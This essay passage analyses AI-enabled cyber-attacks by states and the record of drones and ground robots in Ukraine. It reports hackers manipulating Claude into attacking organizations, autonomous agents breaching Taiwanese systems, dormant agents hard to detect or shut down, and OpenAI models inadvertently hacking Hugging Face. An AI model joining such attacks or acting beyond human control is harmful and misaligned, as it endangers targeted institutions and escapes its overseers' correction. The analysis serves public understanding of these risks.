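No comparable budget is public for China. Outsiders know about Chinese hacking from investigators who found traces of it, and their findings concern espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated its model Claude into attacking about 30 organizations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work under human supervision.

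In June 2026 researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing stolen source code, exploit scripts and logs. The servers' Chinese operators had used Claude Code with DeepSeek V4-Pro to rework exploits and get around defenses, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). They took employee data from a Thai government system and broke into the Afghan government's citizen complaints system.

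An attack on Taiwan the next month relied even less on people. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reports that over four days, a system coordinating up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and copied 2,500 personnel records. It also reached the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream, the Israeli firm that discovered the attack, said the agents decided what to do next without human intervention and looked up new techniques when a defense blocked them. Many reports therefore call it the first fully autonomous attack on a government. That label may be too strong, because Taiwan's digital ministry describes a "hybrid approach" in which hackers combined agents with conventional methods. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the ministry noticed the activity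 that same month and that the agencies have since repaired their systems.

Internal documents from the attack were in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream would name a culprit. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and to punish. The Taiwan case fits this argument, since the attackers built their system from open-source agents that anyone could have downloaded.

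The most serious report is also the least certain. American officials told The New York Times that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI (AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)). If so, AI-run attacks now work against much better defenses than those of a complaints system in Kabul. The published account leaves out how far the hackers got and how much of the work Artex did.

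None of these operations is known to have damaged anything, but hidden access used for spying could also be used for sabotage at the start of a war. Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned in 2024 that China had pooled military and civilian AI resources for cyberwarfare and was waiting for chances to damage key infrastructure (Taipei Times, 2024). In September 2026 Google described Chinese hackers who install AI on the networks they breach, which helps them stay hidden (International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026)).

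Less is known about Russia. Google saw Russian military hackers use AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukraine, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Ukraine's computer emergency team had described one such program, LameHug, in July 2025. Once inside a computer, it sent a request to an open-weight Chinese model and ran the commands that came back. This saves a programmer some time, but LameHug is not an agent that can run a whole operation.

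Israel has one of the most capable hacking forces in the world and publishes almost nothing about it. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, which is surveillance rather than cyber-attack. A group called Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, has shut down Iranian petrol stations and in June 2025 destroyed about $90 million of an Iranian exchange's cryptocurrency. There is no public evidence that AI agents carried out these attacks.

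### Why states depend on private laboratories

A government can write an exploit with a few dozen talented people, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. A frontier model requires staff whom only a few companies employ and huge amounts of computing power, so states have to get the models from those companies, steal them, or make do with open-weight ones. When the Army rehearsed the defense of its networks in an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis in April 2026, it invited OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other firms (Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026)). The companies also decide who can use which capabilities. OpenAI at first limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

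This dependence has become most awkward in cryptography. Encryption keeps military messages secret, and digital signatures prove that a software update comes from its maker. A state that could forge signatures would need fewer flaws in individual targets, because their computers would accept its code as genuine. This has happened on a small scale with Flame, an espionage program that researchers exposed in 2012. Its makers forged a Microsoft signature by exploiting an outdated mathematical function, which let them pass the program off as a Windows update.

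In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods.

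By then the US government had known for some time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the laboratories did so. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause. The companies do not mention a pause in their statement, and they argue that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

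Whichever account is right, private companies had discovered something of great military value and were discussing what to do about it with the NSA, whose job is breaking codes. The NSA may already have known of the weaknesses. It also has some power over the companies. VandeHei writes that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

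A discovery like this gives a state a lead only while the company keeps it secret and the targets stay exposed, and both conditions are doubtful. AsiaOne also relays a Financial Times report that security reviews found the two companies' models still vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, and the US government is urging everyone else to switch quickly.

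### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, gives the best-known explanation of why cyber-attacks achieve less than expected. A hacker who attacks a power station has to make the station's own equipment do the damage, whereas a bomb supplies its own destructive force. The hacker therefore depends on flaws in the station's systems and on nobody noticing the attack. Maschmeyer calls this subversion and compares it to the work of undercover agents.

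Three properties make such an attack useful: speed (how soon it is ready), intensity (how much it damages) and control (how far the attacker determines what happens, where and when). Maschmeyer argues that improving one usually makes at least one of the others worse. A hurried attacker learns less about the target and has to use a cruder attack or risk unexpected effects. Greater damage usually requires access to more sensitive equipment, which is better protected and takes longer to understand. An attacker can cause wide damage quickly by letting a program spread on its own, but then has little control over where it goes. So attacks tend to be too slow, too weak or too unpredictable to change the course of a war, though a lucky or very patient attacker can escape these trade-offs.

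*No Shortcuts* (2022), by Max Smeets, examines what states need to carry out cyber-attacks. More than 40 had set up military cyber commands, but few had done anything significant with them. Smeets lists five things a command needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organization to coordinate them. He thinks outsiders pay too much attention to exploits and too little to people, who include system administrators, lawyers and experts on particular machines as well as hackers. Infrastructure includes the servers used to launch an attack and replicas of the target for practice. Spying experience is of limited help, because a force that is good at copying files undetected may never have had to disable a system at the exact time a commander requested.

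### The record from Natanz to Viasat

| Attack | Effect | Recovery | What the attacker did not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | Damaged about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months | Spread to about 100,000 computers |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Cut power to about 225,000 customers | Crews restored it by hand within about six hours | Nothing known |
| Kyiv grid, 2016 | Cut about a fifth of the city's power | Operators restored it in about an hour | Attack on safety equipment failed |
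| NotPetya, 2017 | Caused about $10 billion in damage | Companies rebuilt networks over weeks | Spread worldwide, including to Russia |
| Viasat, 2022 | Disabled tens of thousands of modems | The company shipped replacements | Cut remote links to 5,800 German wind turbines |

Two rich states with excellent intelligence took years to prepare Stuxnet. It harmed only machines that matched its target, but it spread far beyond Natanz, which led to its discovery. The attack delayed Iran's enrichment programme, but the country's total output of enriched uranium kept growing.

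Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid show how much can go wrong even when attackers have good access. In 2015 the hackers spent at least six months inside the power companies' networks, then opened circuit breakers by remote control while the operators watched their own cursors move. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers. The 2016 attack was meant to cause more harm, according to a later analysis by the security firm Dragos. The attackers tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from surges, so that restoring power would damage it. But their program wrote the relays' network addresses backwards, so the commands never arrived.

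The largest test of cyber-attack in war was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which failed to take Kyiv. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks on Ukraine in about six weeks. Most wiped data, but many ministries and companies could restore it from backups or had moved it abroad. The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company whose network Ukraine's army used, was better planned. About an hour before the ground assault, Russian hackers who had entered through a badly configured remote-access device sent commands that made modems across Europe overwrite their memory. Ukrainian officials at first spoke of a huge loss of communications. One of them, Victor Zhora, later explained that the army relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite links as a backup.

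Some of these attacks did become faster to develop. In October 2022, Russian hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine on a day of heavy missile strikes. The security firm Mandiant estimated that they had developed the part of the attack that affected the grid in as little as two months, by misusing the control system's own software. But the missiles did far more harm to the grid, and getting new transformers takes much longer than resetting breakers.

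Maschmeyer's account fits these cases well, though they are a biased sample. Ukraine had eight years of practice and a lot of foreign help. Successful operations may also stay secret, and no two great powers have used their best cyber-weapons against each other.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

Venezuela may be the strongest counterexample. On January 3, 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and seized President Nicolás Maduro. Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have," and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited Cyber Command among others with opening a path for the helicopters. Unnamed officials later told The New York Times that hackers had cut the power and interfered with radar, and that most of the city had electricity again within minutes. Venezuelan officials also reported physical damage to substations, so it is hard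 to tell how much of the blackout hacking caused.

If the officials' account is accurate, the attackers had excellent control and accepted a small, brief effect. That was enough because troops were already in the air and needed only a short time. The operation is weak evidence of how quickly such an attack can be prepared, because nobody has disclosed how long the preparation took, and Venezuela's air defenses and power grid were already in poor condition.

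The evidence from Iran is thinner, because nobody outside the governments involved can separate the effects of hacking from those of jamming, bombs and surprise. When the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had moved first and disrupted Iranian communications and sensors. The Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used them to follow the bodyguards of senior officials, including those of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who was killed in the opening strikes. If that report is right, hacking mattered most for locating people to bomb. Iran still fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that day and for weeks afterwards.

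A much weaker state can also use cyber-attacks to reach a stronger state's civilians. In August, according to a SecurityWeek item carried by Pipes, hackers linked to Iran had reportedly targeted water systems in Minnesota and at least six other American states.

### Which limits AI removes

AI helps most with speed. Experts take months to study a foreign network and to write and test tools for it, and AI agents can do much of that work in days. But preparation also includes waiting for a spy, a supplier or a maintenance visit to provide a way in. Suppose an attack takes 24 months to prepare, with 18 months of analysis and programming and 6 months of waiting. If agents do the analysis and programming 90 times faster, which is roughly Eubank's ratio of six months to two days, those 18 months shrink to about six days. The whole job still takes a little over six months, so the overall gain is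 large but only about fourfold. As AI takes over more of the expert work, the timetable depends more on how long it takes to get access.

AI agents make cyber-attacks more intense mainly by letting an attacker hit more targets at once. A team of specialists could prepare an attack on one grid, but a thousand agents might prepare simultaneous attacks on many substations, railways and depots. The victim would then have too few engineers to send to every site. Agents add less to an attack on a single well-built target, because the greatest damage still requires knowledge of its particular machinery.

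AI agents could make cyber-attacks easier or harder to control. NotPetya wrecked every vulnerable machine it reached, whereas an agent could recognize that a computer belongs to a hospital and leave it alone. An agent could also notice that a command had failed, and would probably have caught the reversed addresses in 2016. But a commander can predict what a fixed program will do far better than what an agent will do in a network nobody has seen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous." Eubank says that none of the Army's agents has strayed, but they work on a friendly network with people checking on them, while ECHOTRIBBLE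 is meant for enemy networks with hardly any supervision.

Isolated systems make this worse. Once an agent enters an air-gapped network, its owner cannot correct or recall it, and it loses its connection to the data center. The largest models run on racks of specialized chips that a radar network is unlikely to contain, so the agent would have to use a much smaller model or a prepared script. The public scores of frontier models are therefore a poor guide to what ECHOTRIBBLE's software could do where the Army would most like to use it. Smaller models are improving quickly, so this handicap may shrink.

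AI does less to reduce uncertainty about a cyber-attack's effects. A planner who wants to blind an air-defense system at a set time needs to know how its operators will react, whether they have a backup radio, and what changed in the latest upgrade. Testing the attack on a good replica of the system helps, but someone has to steal the information needed to build it. Commanders who doubt that a cyber-weapon will work tend to bring a second weapon, and often use a missile instead.

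A cyber-weapon also tends to stop working once it has been used, because the victim examines the damage, fixes the vulnerability and warns its allies. AI can supply a new exploit sooner than people could, but a new exploit is little help after the victim has disconnected the link the attacker came in through.

Repair relies on things an attacker's AI can't easily block, such as spare modems, paper procedures and engineers with vans. An attacker could keep striking until the spares run out, which is one reason the number of attacks it can launch matters. The victim's own AI will also help it find the intruder and rebuild.

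Of the five things on Smeets's list, AI can supply many of the exploits and tools and replace some of the people, but it doesn't supply the organization. Cyber Command is the richest cyber force in the world and has access to some of the best models, yet Matishak found that current and former officials could not tell where its AI work was centered. One described everyone "doing their own 'home brew' thing."

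### Whether past failures still predict anything

Rosen and Kraprayoon, writing in Foreign Affairs, think the old trade-off may no longer hold. AI agents already do in minutes what takes experts hours. Rosen and Kraprayoon argue that agents could soon embed themselves across critical sectors, lie dormant for long periods, and then delete enough data to halt large parts of an economy. These agents would be hard to detect and shut down because they would operate without human support. In a joint statement in June 2026, intelligence officials from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) put the timeline for AI-enabled threats at "not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

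They have a good historical argument. Every attacker in the table was short of experts, so it had to choose a few targets. Nobody has seen what happens when a state attacks thousands of networks at once, with a separate plan for each. Fifteen years of small attacks may be a poor guide to this, just as early bombing raids with a handful of aircraft were a poor guide to the air campaigns of the Second World War.

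Dormant agents, however, have to survive until they are needed. Suppose a state has hidden agents in 100 military networks, and defenders find and remove 3 percent of those remaining each month. About 69 are left after one year and 48 after two. The state could plant new ones, but it would never be sure which were still working, and if the agents resemble one another, each discovery might lead defenders to the rest. The 3 percent is a guess, and defenders with better AI would remove more. Evasion is also the skill in which the newest models have improved least.

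Agents that can run for months without instructions are harder to detect, partly because nobody communicates with them, but this also means that nobody can instruct them to stop when the crisis ends. A government that values control will therefore hesitate to release thousands of them, since doing so means accepting the risk Maschmeyer described.

Rosen and Kraprayoon's argument is convincing for civilian economies, which run on ordinary software, patch slowly and have many small operators like the water systems in Minnesota. It is weaker for armed forces, which keep separate networks, train to fight without communications, and can keep firing after their headquarters has lost its computers, as Iran's forces did. A mass deletion of data would be catastrophic for a large country and might persuade its government to give way in a crisis, but the country would still have its army and a strong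 reason to use it.

In Caracas, a few minutes of darkness helped because helicopters were on their way. To exploit a few days of confusion in China or the United States, a state would need forces that could cross an ocean and destroy or seize thousands of military sites before repairs were finished.

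## How a robot soldier works and how well today's machines fight

Advocates of the military route expect robots to supply the forces needed to back up a cyber-attack, but the robots now at war are much simpler than the ones in their scenarios. In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian unit guarded a crossroads for 45 days with a Droid TW 12.7, a low uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a heavy machine gun, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The vehicle's operator sat about 10 kilometers away. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts its price at $10,000 to $30,000.

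### From sensing to reporting

An engagement at the crossroads began with a drone overhead, which watched the approaches and sent images to the operator, because bushes block most of the view from a camera close to the ground. Thermal cameras pick out warm bodies at night, but fog, some kinds of smoke, and mud on the lens can blind them. Judging distance through a camera is also hard. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. None of its four cameras clearly showed what its tracks were about to hit, and Rivero once spent nearly forty minutes getting it down a shallow ravine.

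The robot or its operator also has to work out where the robot is. Satellite positioning does this cheaply in peacetime, but the signals are so faint at the ground that a small jammer drowns them out. A robot can instead calculate its position from its own accelerations, as submarines do, though the error grows with the square of the time. If the accelerometer is off by a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the calculated position is off by 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 kilometers after ten. Some drones therefore compare the camera's view with stored images of the ground, which works until snow, darkness or shelling changes how the ground looks. With most ground robots, a person works out the position by recognizing landmarks on the video.

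Software can help recognize targets. The Droid's maker, DevDroid, has added a system that detects people and movement and points them out to the operator, according to Australia's Lowy Institute. Such software learns from many labeled pictures and may fail on anything missing from them. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which US Marines tried to reach a robot without its software detecting them. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, one dressed as a fir tree, and all succeeded. Decoys cause the opposite error, since a wooden tank with a heater inside can draw a missile.

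Civilians are a harder problem, because even a small error rate matters when they greatly outnumber the fighters. Suppose a village holds 10 fighters and 500 civilians, and the software correctly flags 95 percent of the fighters as targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians. It will flag nine or ten fighters and 25 civilians, so most of the people it flags will be civilians.

The operator at the crossroads decided when to shoot. Ukrainian officials told Defense One that people must keep making this decision because children and old people still live near the front, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a similar division of labor across Ukraine's forces. AI improves navigation, target tracking and the analysis of drone video, but the systems typically don't find,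 choose and attack a target by themselves.

People also do most of the driving. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary by the defense analyst Jacob Parakilas, points out that self-driving taxis still have trouble on city streets, even with traffic laws and lane markings to follow. A battlefield has mud, craters and wire instead. A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions, rough terrain and Russian drones stop four out of five robots from reaching their destination.

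Firing is easier to automate. Motors can keep a gun on a moving target while software corrects for distance, much as the Phalanx gun does on a warship. But nobody is beside the robot's gun to reload it or clear a jam. A Ukrainian spokesperson also told Defense One that there is "never enough" ammunition or battery life.

Finally, the robot sends back video so the operator can see what happened. Rivero writes that Starlink satellite terminals often provide as little as 10 megabits per second, so the picture is poor, and that both Russian jammers and Ukraine's own transmitters interfere with Ukraine's robots. Automation is much more advanced in offices behind the front. CSIS estimates that AI replaces 99 percent of the human labor in extracting intelligence from sound and text.

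### Why jamming pushes designers toward autonomy

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. The pilot steers by radio, and the radio link tends to fail at the worst moment. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If *P* is a transmitter's power and *d* its distance from the drone, the jamming signal is stronger than the pilot's by a factor of

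(*P*jammer / *P*pilot) × (*d*pilot / *d*jammer)².

If the pilot's transmitter and a jammer are equally powerful, a drone 10 kilometers from the pilot and 1 kilometer from the jammer receives the jamming 100 times more strongly than the pilot's signal. At 100 meters from the jammer, the jamming is about 10,000 times stronger. So a jammer mounted on the target does the most harm during the final dive, when steering matters most. Hills and trees can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

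A pilot can avoid jamming by flying the drone on a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind it. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's use one. The cable adds weight and limits range, and explosions or branches can cut it.

Automatic guidance lets a drone avoid jamming without a cable. Once the pilot has marked a target, software tracks it from frame to frame in the camera image and steers the drone to keep it in the center. According to Trench Art, Ukrainian units adopted such guidance on a large scale for FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia's Tyuvik drone also homes in on a target selected by its operator.

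This kind of autonomy is limited, but stronger jamming can force the software to do more. If a jammer cuts the link two kilometers from the target instead of 300 meters, the pilot may have only a few dark pixels to mark. The software then has to recognize the target itself as the drone gets closer, or search for one. This requires a computer on the drone, since a remote one would need the same vulnerable link, and the added hardware makes each drone more expensive. Nets, shotguns and decoys can still defeat the drone. Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack if a school bus drives up beside the truck.

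### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

The most quoted evidence for automatic guidance is a March 2025 CSIS finding, reported by Breaking Defense (2025), that autonomous navigation had raised drones' success rates from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. On average, a unit uses between six and seven drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate and about 1.3 at 75 percent.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting figure. In the summer of 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that manually flown drones hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time (cited in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*). From the middle of that range, a rise to 75 percent would not quite double the rate. In a 2025 article for War on the Rocks, Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who flew FPV drones in Ukraine, gave two figures for one unit. About 43 percent of its sorties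 hit their target, but only 20 to 30 percent of requested attacks did, because the unit turned many down due to weather, faulty equipment or jamming. Both figures are valid, but using the lower one as the "before" makes the software look much better.

The figures for automatic guidance also have problems. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports that developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate, while frontline commanders reported mixed results and still rated human pilots higher. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that a Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones credits the partly AI-run Hornet with a hit rate of more than 80 percent. The channel has no reason to flatter Ukraine, but its figure could be too high because Russians near the target would not see every drone that crashed on the way.

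Nobody has published a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with the software on and off. The best units may have received it first and used it on the easiest targets. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target, and Jajcay wrote that many of the unit's sorties struck targets that another weapon had already hit. Automatic guidance almost certainly helps where jamming is heavy, because a drone without it often cannot finish its attack. A gain of two to four times seems plausible there, and a much smaller one where the radio works.

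### How a swarm divides the work

When a commander orders a swarm to destroy the vehicles in a wood, software splits the order into jobs. In the simplest design, a single computer assigns every drone its target. This produces good plans, but the swarm loses its coordination if the enemy destroys the computer or cuts it off. Other designs use an auction. Each drone scores each target using its distance from the target, its battery and its warhead, and exchanges scores with its neighbors. The drone with the best score takes the target, the others move on to the remaining ones, and the group recalculates when a drone crashes or a new target appears.

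Drones that lose contact with each other can end up attacking the same targets. Suppose ten drones attack ten vehicles, and each drone destroys the one vehicle it attacks. With working links, they destroy all ten. If jamming splits them into two groups of five that can exchange data only within the group, and each group picks five vehicles at random, they destroy 7.5 on average. If all ten drones are isolated and choose at random, the average falls to about 6.5. Designers can limit the loss by assigning each drone its own sector before launch, but an isolated drone then cannot help in a sector that turns out to have more targets.

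Working links can also spread mistakes, because a drone that misidentifies an ambulance may pass the error to the rest of the swarm. The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of drones. Three drones form 3 pairs, eight form 28, and a million would form about 500 billion, so a very large swarm would have to work in small groups that share only summaries.

Demonstrations of drone swarms are well ahead of their use in combat. In 2016, American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew in formation without a leader. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used swarm software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones and at most eight. These are the largest combat swarms for which there is reasonably good public evidence. They are far smaller than the swarms of millions Amodei imagines,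 although the software might manage larger groups than its users have tried in combat.

### Four bodies compared

| Body | Cost | Endurance | Load | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | About $500 | 10 to 30 minutes | 1 to 3 kg | Usually one flight, by design |
| Wheeled or tracked vehicle | $10,000 to $30,000 for the Droid | About 5 hours on an average supply trip | About 200 kg | 3 or 4 missions near Kupiansk |
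| Four-legged robot | Several thousand dollars or more | A few hours | About 7 kg for one small model | Little combat evidence |
| Humanoid (Phantom) | Target of under $20,000 | Target of 6 hours | 36 kg | No combat evidence |

Flying drones are fast, and mud and mines don't stop them, but they carry little and cannot stay anywhere for long. Ground vehicles make up for both weaknesses. One Ukrainian unit used a single Termit robot for 18 supply trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, according to the Lowy Institute. Rivero reports loads of up to 450 pounds. A ground vehicle can also carry a far bigger bomb than a small aircraft. In January 2026, the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of one loaded with 12 anti-tank mines attacking a building that sheltered Russian troops.

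Ground vehicles are slow, though, and enemy drones target them. The commander of a robot unit says in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) that machines near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, when they used to last 12 to 15. If the risk is the same on every mission, the chance of losing a robot on each one has risen from about 7 percent to almost 30 percent. For a $20,000 robot, the average cost per mission has risen from roughly $1,500 to $5,700. That is still cheap compared with sending a soldier, but a brigade needs a steady supply of new machines.

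Legs would help robots on stairs and rubble. Tollast, an analyst at the London research institute RUSI, expects four-legged robots at the front well before humanoids (BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*). The robot dogs that have reached Ukraine are small. Agence France-Presse saw one in 2024 that could carry about 7 kilograms, enough for a camera or some ammunition but not a wounded soldier.

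Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues that wheeled and tracked machines still beat humanoids because they are simpler, cheaper, lower to the ground and possibly harder to destroy. If a motor fails, a vehicle stays upright and may still be able to shoot, while a humanoid falls over. A humanoid also uses power just to stand still. The Ukrainian army similarly describes humanoids as heavy, expensive and likely to topple.

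The usual case for humanoids is that people built the world for human bodies. Sankaet Pathak, who runs the American company Foundation, says they could use existing tools and weapons. The argument is strongest for fighting inside buildings, with their ladders, door handles and narrow stairs, and Parakilas agrees that infantry can cross obstacles that no robot can. But the argument assumes a humanoid that moves about as well as a person, and nobody has shown one doing that under fire.

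### Humanoids in trials

Foundation's robot, the Phantom, has attracted the most attention. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company has a $24 million Pentagon research contract and had built around ten robots by September. In June, Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* reported that the current version has no battery or weatherproofing, cannot get up after a fall, and has hands too weak to fire a gun.

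Two Phantoms went to Ukraine in February 2026. 吴 (2026), in *人形机器人上战场*, an article in China Youth Daily, says they did battlefield reconnaissance, while Pathak has said they helped move large objects. The Phantom needs an outside power supply and dry weather, so it can't have scouted very far, and this was probably a trial near the fighting rather than combat. The article adds that the Phantom did much the same things as earlier tracked robots, and that its heat signature looks almost exactly like a soldier's, which might make it a good decoy.

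In September the US Army named five winners from 103 proposals in a humanoid competition. Only one is a complete robot, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions*. It is "Alex", an armored robot with 29 joints from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The other winners are two power systems, touch sensors for fingertips, and control software, which suggests the Army is still looking for basic parts. Robert Griffin, of the institute that built Alex, told the BBC that such robots cannot handle open-ended uncertainty.

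On December 3, 2026, Chinese state television showed the country's latest machine, a humanoid from the state arms maker Norinco. It crawled, placed a dummy demolition charge and guided three four-legged robots, according to Noude's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026). China has prototypes for engineering, chemical defense and reconnaissance, but it is not known whether any combat unit has received one, according to 박's *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* (2026). The film came out just before a major arms show and does not make clear how much of the performance a human controlled. An operator can direct the movements of Norinco's earlier Fuxi humanoid in real time, according to People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026).

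None of these trials is evidence that a humanoid can fight. In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, challenged developers to achieve the first "confirmed battlefield result" with a humanoid within six months, which implies that nobody had done it yet. Progress could still be quick. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) expects the pace to depend partly on good training data, and a company can collect more of it with every robot it puts to work. However, better software alone will not increase a robot's battery capacity.

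### What ground robots have done in Ukraine

Ukraine's Defense Ministry counted 7,511 missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, with a total of 111,377 over the eight months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most of the missions delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded. The published count doesn't include how many robots failed to arrive or return, so a robot that hits a mine halfway may count the same as one that delivers its load.

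Assaults are rare. UNITED24 Media reports dozens, while a single company of the 3rd Assault Brigade told Agence France-Presse in April that it had carried out more than 100 attacks (South China Morning Post). The two sources probably define an assault differently, but even a few hundred would be well under one percent of all missions.

The 45-day defense of the crossroads is the best-known case of a robot holding ground. The claim comes from the corps that carried it out, which called it the first fully robotic defense of a position. The robot drove forward each day and returned to cover in the evening, as its company commander explained in Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Replacing an infantry team in a very dangerous place is an achievement, but the reports don't include how many Russians attacked or how hard they tried.

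In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without any soldiers taking part, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* (2026). The defenders surrendered. 404 Media relays a Wall Street Journal account of an assault by robots and 50 aerial drones, after which soldiers moved in to secure the position. Robots can evidently drive defenders out of a trench or make them surrender, but people still have to search the bunkers, guard the prisoners and hold the position.

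In November, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines with no soldiers, the largest known attack of this kind, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe expects later attempts to do better because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands. BFM.ru's *ВС РФ отразили атаку украинских наземных роботов в Запорожской области* reports that in July, Russian forces beat off two tracked robots with machine guns after Russian aircraft or drones spotted them. Each side publicizes the attacks that went well for it, so the published cases can't provide a success rate.

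Robots appear to save lives. Ukraine's General Staff claims that they have cut casualties by up to 30 percent, though that figure may describe only the best unit. They do less to reduce the number of people an army needs, because a remote-controlled robot still needs an operator, and Ukrainian brigades also keep workshops of ten to twelve people to repair their drones and ground robots. One Ukrainian company that builds both robots and armored vehicles says the robots complement the vehicles rather than replace them (Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*).

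### Russia's robots

Russia has reportedly developed 32 types of ground robot and used at least 20 of them in combat (Amir, 2026, *'Not 300 but almost'*). These counts give little indication of how many robots Russia has, and some types may have fought only once. The Lowy Institute describes a sharp increase in Russian use of ground robots in the winter of 2025, along with work on vehicles that launch FPV drones and on a swarm concept called Roy (Russian for "swarm").

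The Russian machine closest to full autonomy may be the V2U, an attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025. According to the agency, the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, and it can search for and choose a target on its own. The agency based this on wreckage, which included a small Nvidia computer commonly used in robotics. Wreckage is better evidence of what the drone's designers intended than of how often the drone picks the right target.

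Russia has used drones most effectively against supply routes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) explains that Russian forces spent the spring and summer of 2025 attacking the routes to Pokrovsk, which weakened Ukraine's defenders and let small groups of Russian infantry slip between their positions. The drones made the advance possible, but it took months and still needed infantry.

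### Have drones transformed war?

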